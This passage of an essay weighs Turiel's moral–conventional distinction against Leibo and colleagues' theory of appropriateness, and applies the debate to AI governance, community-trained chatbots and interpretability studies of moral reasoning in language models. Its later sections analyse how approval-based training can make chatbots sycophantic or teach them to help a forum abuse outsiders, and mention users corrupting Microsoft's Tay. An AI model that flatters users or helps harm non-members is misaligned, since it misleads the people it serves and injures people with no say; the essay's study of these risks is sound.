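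However, a sanction is neither true nor false, so on this reading the abolitionist is no more right than the slaveholder who scolds her for speaking up. This reading also fits some sentences badly. Someone can say, "If slavery is wrong, then it is wrong to buy sugar that slaves have grown," without condemning slavery, so "wrong" must have some meaning there besides expressing disapproval. In the 1960s, the philosopher Peter Geach raised this problem for similar accounts of moral language.

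### Describing approval without endorsing it

The simplest reply is that the theory describes people's judgments and does not justify them. Historians can explain why a town approved of slavery without approving of it themselves. This is Frankena's distinction between classifying a judgment as moral and calling it correct.

The reply works well for the word "appropriate", which Leibo and colleagues use for an act's standing in a community. It works less well for their account of "X is moral", because that is a claim about what speakers mean, and the abolitionist seems to be a counterexample. They could drop this claim and keep their explanation of how norms spread, since people can learn from one another's disapproval whatever the word "moral" means.

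A larger problem is that Leibo and colleagues judge norms as well as describe them. They recommend ways of building AI systems, and they call some forms of appropriateness pathological because these damage "collective flourishing", meaning a society's ability to cooperate, adapt and innovate. If this standard counts the flourishing of enslaved people, slavery fails it, and the abolitionist was right by it whatever her neighbours thought. But a description of how norms work cannot explain why we should care about flourishing, or whose flourishing to count.

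### Reform from values people already hold

The political scientists James March and Johan Olsen argue that demands for reform come from people's sense of who they are at least as much as from weighing advantages and disadvantages. Leibo and colleagues adopt this view in their model, where a person decides what to do by asking what kind of situation this is, what kind of person she is, and what such a person does in such a situation. The abolitionist might see a slave auction as the sale of her neighbours, think of herself as a Christian, and conclude that Christians do not sell their neighbours.

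She is then using values that the town already has. Leibo and colleagues add that people call a norm moral partly to claim that it overrides other norms and applies widely, and she makes both claims for the command to love one's neighbour. She could therefore be right that the town is inconsistent if it accepts the command and still holds auctions. Her use of shared values also explains how she could persuade anyone.

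Some of her listeners may already agree with her. Leibo and colleagues point out that people who dislike a norm often keep quiet until speaking out becomes less risky, and opinion can then change fast. Laws can also change opinion. A 2019 study by Ofosu and colleagues used the different times at which American states legalised same-sex marriage to show that legalisation itself changed attitudes.

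But slaveholders were often Christians too, and quoted scripture to defend slavery. They could answer the same three questions and reach the opposite conclusion, and the procedure does not determine which side has applied the shared value correctly. And if a society had no value that counted against slavery, then by this procedure nobody in it could rightly call slavery wrong, however much the enslaved people suffered.

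### Rorty's quilt

*A Guide to the Theory of Appropriateness Papers*, an online index of the series, describes the pragmatism of the American philosopher Richard Rorty as a major theme of the papers on AI. Rorty compared moral progress to sewing a large quilt out of many different pieces, rather than to "getting a clearer vision of something true and deep." Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) base their proposals for AI on this comparison in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*.

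Pragmatists think it is a mistake to demand a neutral standpoint for judging norms. In their view, we condemn slavery by our own values because we have no others to use, and this doesn't make the condemnation less sincere. A pragmatist can still say that the abolitionist was right.

He gives up the claim that the slaveholder is mistaken by any standard other than ours. The slaveholder can equally say that she was wrong by his standard. Believers in objective moral truth may not persuade the slaveholder either, but they can say he is wrong whether or not anyone ever does.

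Leibo and colleagues reject the charge of relativism. They compare a society to a quilt, whose strength depends on its stitching, whatever its pattern. They argue that researchers can study what holds a society together, such as courts and habits of compromise, as rigorously as anything else. This is true, but these things can also hold a slaveholding society together. In 1820 and 1850, the United States Congress kept the peace between free and slave states for a time through compromises that left millions of people in slavery.

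Leibo and colleagues also deny that "anything goes". Many societies condemn war crimes, and they defend such condemnations as principles that people have constructed to protect pluralism and stop coexistence from breaking down. They could defend the condemnation of slavery in the same way. But this seems to be the wrong reason to condemn these acts. If an army massacred an isolated people with whom nobody else would ever have to live, most of us would say the massacre was wrong because of what it did to the victims.

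The 2025 paper also goes further than the 2024 one, which left open the possibility that every lasting society needs norms that limit harm. Leibo and colleagues argue that people generally cannot tell which of their own rules are vital and which are silly, because they punish breaches of both in the same way. In a footnote, they dismiss Turiel as "effectively rebutted" by cross-cultural evidence. This is too quick, because children distinguish moral rules from conventions even though they expect punishment for breaking either, and in the seven societies that Fessler and colleagues studied, an authority's approval rarely changed people's judgments.

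### What domain theory can offer a reformer

Domain theorists can explain more easily what the abolitionist means. A four-year-old who says that hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it is not reporting what people at her school approve of. Similarly, the abolitionist says that slavery is wrong even though her society and its laws allow it. Her claim can be true even if all her neighbours reject it, and she could have reached it by considering what slavery does to people.

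Domain theorists must then explain why so many of her neighbours, who had the same ability, did not agree with her. Some of them probably held false beliefs, for example that enslaved people were content. Others may have cared only about harm to people like themselves, as the children in Rhodes and Chalik's study did when they accepted harm to another group unless a rule forbade it. But if people often reason about harm only within their own group, the ability Turiel describes is not enough to produce abolitionists, and something else must extend their concern to people outside it.

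The theory also cannot prove that she was right. Suppose researchers asked everyone alive Turiel's questions about slavery, and everyone answered that it would be wrong in any country and under any law. The survey would show only what people think. If such agreement were proof, a survey in a century when most people accepted slavery would have proved that slavery was not wrong.

To reach a conclusion about slavery itself, we need a moral premise as well as facts:

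1. Slavery causes great suffering and takes away people's freedom.
2. It is wrong to do this to anyone without a very good reason.
3. Slaveholders had no such reason.
4. Therefore, slavery was wrong.

Domain theorists have evidence that many people accept something like the second premise, but only a philosophical argument could show that it is true. Alan Gewirth, whose work Turiel drew on for his questions, offered such an argument, claiming that anyone who acts for a purpose must, to be consistent, grant everyone else a right to freedom and well-being. Many philosophers doubt that consistency requires this. A conventionalist can accept all four steps, because a premise may be true even if people learn it from one another's disapproval.

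### AI systems for people who disagree

Leibo and colleagues think that much of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human goals or values, relies on an "Axiom of Rational Convergence". This is the idea that rational people with enough time and information, and without bias or coercion, would end up agreeing on a single ethics. Their main example is the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that a powerful AI should aim at what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished they were.

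Leibo and colleagues doubt that people would converge, because many disagreements persist however much education or information people have. They also fear that developers who believe they have found the correct values will impose them on everyone else. They would instead ask how people can live together despite disagreeing. Legislators, for example, may disagree about almost everything and still pass laws, because they all follow the legislature's procedures.

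Leibo and colleagues therefore think that no single standard of behaviour can suit every AI system. In an example from the 2024 paper, one language model runs both a comedy-writing assistant and a technical support service. A customer seeking help with a broken printer could reasonably complain about jokes, but someone using the comedy app couldn't. Most chatbots lack information about who is using them or why, so their developers make them bland enough for almost any setting. Leibo and colleagues also count needless refusals as inappropriate.

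They propose to divide authority over AI systems among several levels, an arrangement that the political economist Elinor Ostrom called polycentric governance.

| Who decides | What they decide |
|---|---|
| **Governments** | Legal standards for AI systems and for the companies and groups that run them |
| **Companies that train base models** | Basic safety, ethical and legal safeguards in the model that everyone else adapts |
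| **Communities and app developers** | What is appropriate for their own members or purpose |
| **Individual users** | Personal preferences, within the limits set above |

A community could write down some of its rules and give them to an AI system as instructions. It could teach the subtler ones by further training, which changes the model itself. Much of this training would use sanctions. The system could learn from users' ratings and tone, conversations they abandon, and records of whom moderators have banned. It could also watch members correct one another.

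Correcting a chatbot, like any kind of punishment, takes effort, so community members may leave it to others. The few who do it may be malicious. In 2016, a group of users deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to say offensive things. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a system should judge how trustworthy its users are, and that developers should test a newly learned norm before the system acts on it.

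Communities will need some protection against AI systems that manipulate or ignore their feedback. Leibo and colleagues want feedback mechanisms that become stronger when something tries to subvert them, which is a good aim but still needs a method. Alignment researchers could add that a community can customise a system only if the system reliably does what the community asks, and making it do so reliably is itself an alignment problem.

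These proposals also depend less on the theory of appropriateness than they seem to. A domain theorist could let communities choose an AI system's manners, sense of humour and forms of address, since these are conventional or personal matters. Someone who thinks all norms are conventions might still want to impose her own on everyone. Letting communities decide reflects a commitment to toleration, which people can hold or reject under either theory. The practical disagreement is about the safeguards in the base model. Leibo and colleagues treat these as one more thing for people to negotiate, while a domain theorist would probably say that some of them should stay in place regardless of what the negotiators decide.

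### A community that approves of harming outsiders

Leibo and colleagues note that members of a group may think it immoral to steal from one another but acceptable to steal from outsiders. An AI system that faithfully learned such a group's norms would also learn that stealing from outsiders is acceptable.

Suppose a forum has 1,000 members, and its chatbot helps some of them write abusive messages to people in a minority group outside the forum. If 900 members approve (+1 each) and 100 disapprove (−1 each), the average reaction among members is (900 − 100) / 1,000 = 0.8, and the chatbot learns to keep helping.

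The victims are not members, so the chatbot does not receive their reactions. If there are 2,000 victims, all opposed, including them lowers the average to (900 − 100 − 2,000) / 3,000 = −0.4. If there are only 200, the average is still (900 − 100 − 200) / 1,200 = 0.5. Counting the victims would therefore protect a large minority but not a small one. To protect both, the designers would have to give serious harm more weight than mild approval, or forbid such harm outright, and a tally of approval gives them no reason to do either.

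Leibo and colleagues want an AI system to learn mainly from the people who use it, partly because Laura Weidinger and colleagues found in 2024 that people who share a writer's social identity judge more accurately whether his writing is toxic. This finding supports asking drag queens about the insults they exchange as jokes, but it doesn't justify asking only the senders of abuse whether it is abusive.

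The higher levels of governance could step in. Leibo and colleagues discuss an extremist social network that instructs its chatbot to deny the Holocaust. They ask whether the company behind the base model should prevent this, or whether doing so would be an improper use of its power, and conclude that the answer depends on the law and the circumstances. They suggest involving many groups in drafting a policy that respects niche communities without crossing other people's "red lines."

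Many people will want a firmer answer in this case. But layered governance has a larger weakness, which is that every level may share the prejudice. It restrains a hateful forum in a society that mostly disapproves of hatred. In the abolitionist's town, the users, developers, companies and government could all have approved of a system that helped track down runaway slaves.

Leibo and colleagues also hope that communities that tolerate discrimination will attract few new users. But some people will join a hostile community because it is hostile. They acknowledge that members may also find it hard to leave once their friends are there, and the victims may have no say in whether the community survives.

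A fixed rule against harming people without good reason would give outsiders more protection, but somebody has to decide what a good reason is. People disagree about caning pupils and punishing criminals even when they agree about unprovoked attacks. Leibo and colleagues warn that supposedly neutral principles reflect the assumptions of whoever writes them. Their warning is a strong argument for consulting widely on the details of such a rule, but a weak one against having the rule at all.

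### When approval rewards flattery

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Leibo and colleagues cite several studies in which language models slanted their answers toward beliefs that users had stated. They are unsure how much sycophancy polarises people, since users don't learn what their friends think from a chatbot's agreement. They know of no evidence that training chatbots to be neutral makes users less polarised, and think such training may backfire.

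Learning from users' sanctions could easily make sycophancy worse. Suppose a user who is wrong about something approves of 90% of answers that agree with him and 40% of answers that correct him. With the same scoring as before, agreeing with him averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and correcting him averages 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so a system that learns from him alone will learn to agree with him.

A community can sometimes fix this. Suppose nine other members also read the answers, and each approves of 80% of corrections but only 30% of answers that repeat the mistake. Correcting him then earns 9 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 5.2 in total, and agreeing earns 9 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = −2.8. This advantage of learning norms from a group disappears if all ten people make the same mistake and react as the first user did, because agreeing then earns 8 and correcting them earns −2.

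On some questions, people eventually find out that they were wrong. Leibo and colleagues describe communities of forecasters who praise one another for revising their beliefs, and whose forecasts improve as a result. If such a group rewarded flattery, its predictions would start to fail. A community that wrongly approves of cruelty might never see such a failure, so its AI system could go on telling it that it is right.

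The danger may be greatest with companion chatbots, which build a personal relationship with one user. Leibo and colleagues describe a man who exchanged racist memes with a friend as a joke, came to believe them within six months, and then allegedly committed a violent attack. They point out that a chatbot that mirrored his humour could have had the same effect. They therefore suggest that companion chatbots should represent the norms of the wider society and mildly reproach users who break them.

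This is sensible, but it is in some tension with their worry about AI systems that sanction people. They find the idea of a government requiring every chatbot to teach good manners rather dystopian. They judge whether a reproach is proper by whether people regard it as legitimate, and the man with the memes presumably would not. A domain theorist could add that his jokes, unlike bad manners, encouraged violence, but she would still have to decide who may act on that difference.

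### Do language models separate moral rules from conventions?

If language models recognise the distinction themselves, looking inside one might seem a way to settle the dispute. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) examined 14 fairly small models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differed in a few words, such as one about comforting a crying child and one about mocking it. Some pairs differed morally, and others in prudence, etiquette, beauty or the quality of evidence. Five people who did not know the intended categories rated the pairs, and 227 pairs passed.

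The researchers tested which attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier words to later ones, affected a model's verdicts. They copied a head's output from one version of a phrase into the other and measured how much the verdict changed. The heads that mattered most for moral verdicts mattered about as much for the other norms. Their share of the total effect on moral pairs was 1.00 times their share on the other normative pairs when the prompt contained the word "morally", and 0.90 times when it didn't. Disabling these heads removed a fifth to a quarter of a model's preference for the better version, for moral and other norms alike.

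The models could still distinguish the norms. When asked which of five standards a phrase was "a matter of", they favoured the same one as the human raters 81% to 92% of the time, whereas guessing would match 20% of the time. In seven of the eight models tested this way, removing the category information weakened moral verdicts by 2% to 11%.

This looks rather like Sripada and Stich's single system for norms, with labels attached. But the same heads also responded when something good or bad merely happened to a person, so they seem to be involved in evaluation generally. Only 22 of the 107 non-moral normative pairs concerned etiquette, the category closest to Turiel's conventions. The tests measured which word a model favoured, not whether it would call an act wrong after an authority had permitted it. Liga and colleagues take no side in the psychological debate.

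A model that answered Turiel's questions exactly as children do would not settle whether all norms are learned conventions, because its training text already contains the distinction between moral and conventional norms. A domain theorist can say that people worked out the distinction by thinking about harm and wrote it down, and that the model copied it. A conventionalist can say that the model has never felt pain, so other people's words must be enough to teach the distinction. The model's answers would show that the distinction can be learned from text that contains it, but not how it got into the text.

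Other studies also suggest that models reflect their training text. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports that models represent six kinds of moral concern, such as care and loyalty, as distinct but related, and that the relations among them follow the statistics of that text. According to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), models adapt their moral justifications to the political identity that a prompt suggests, and do worse on a test of Kohlberg's stages when the language or wording changes. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) points out that models have no childhood, and that a high score on Kohlberg's scale may show only that a model is good at talking about rights and principles.

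A more informative experiment would train a model on stories about an invented society that include the characters' approval and disapproval but omit any statement about which rules depend on authority or custom, and any explanation that cites harm. If the model still distinguished moral from conventional rules, patterns of sanctions would be enough to teach the distinction. Such stories would be hard to write, because one in which people scream when someone hits them and shrug when someone wears pajamas already conveys much of what Turiel's onlooker is supposed to notice.

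Developers could use the moral–conventional distinction without knowing where it comes from. They might let communities change a base model's rules of etiquette but not its rules against hurting people. The model would need to classify requests more reliably than the models Liga and colleagues tested, whose classifications differed from the human raters' for 8% to 19% of the phrases.
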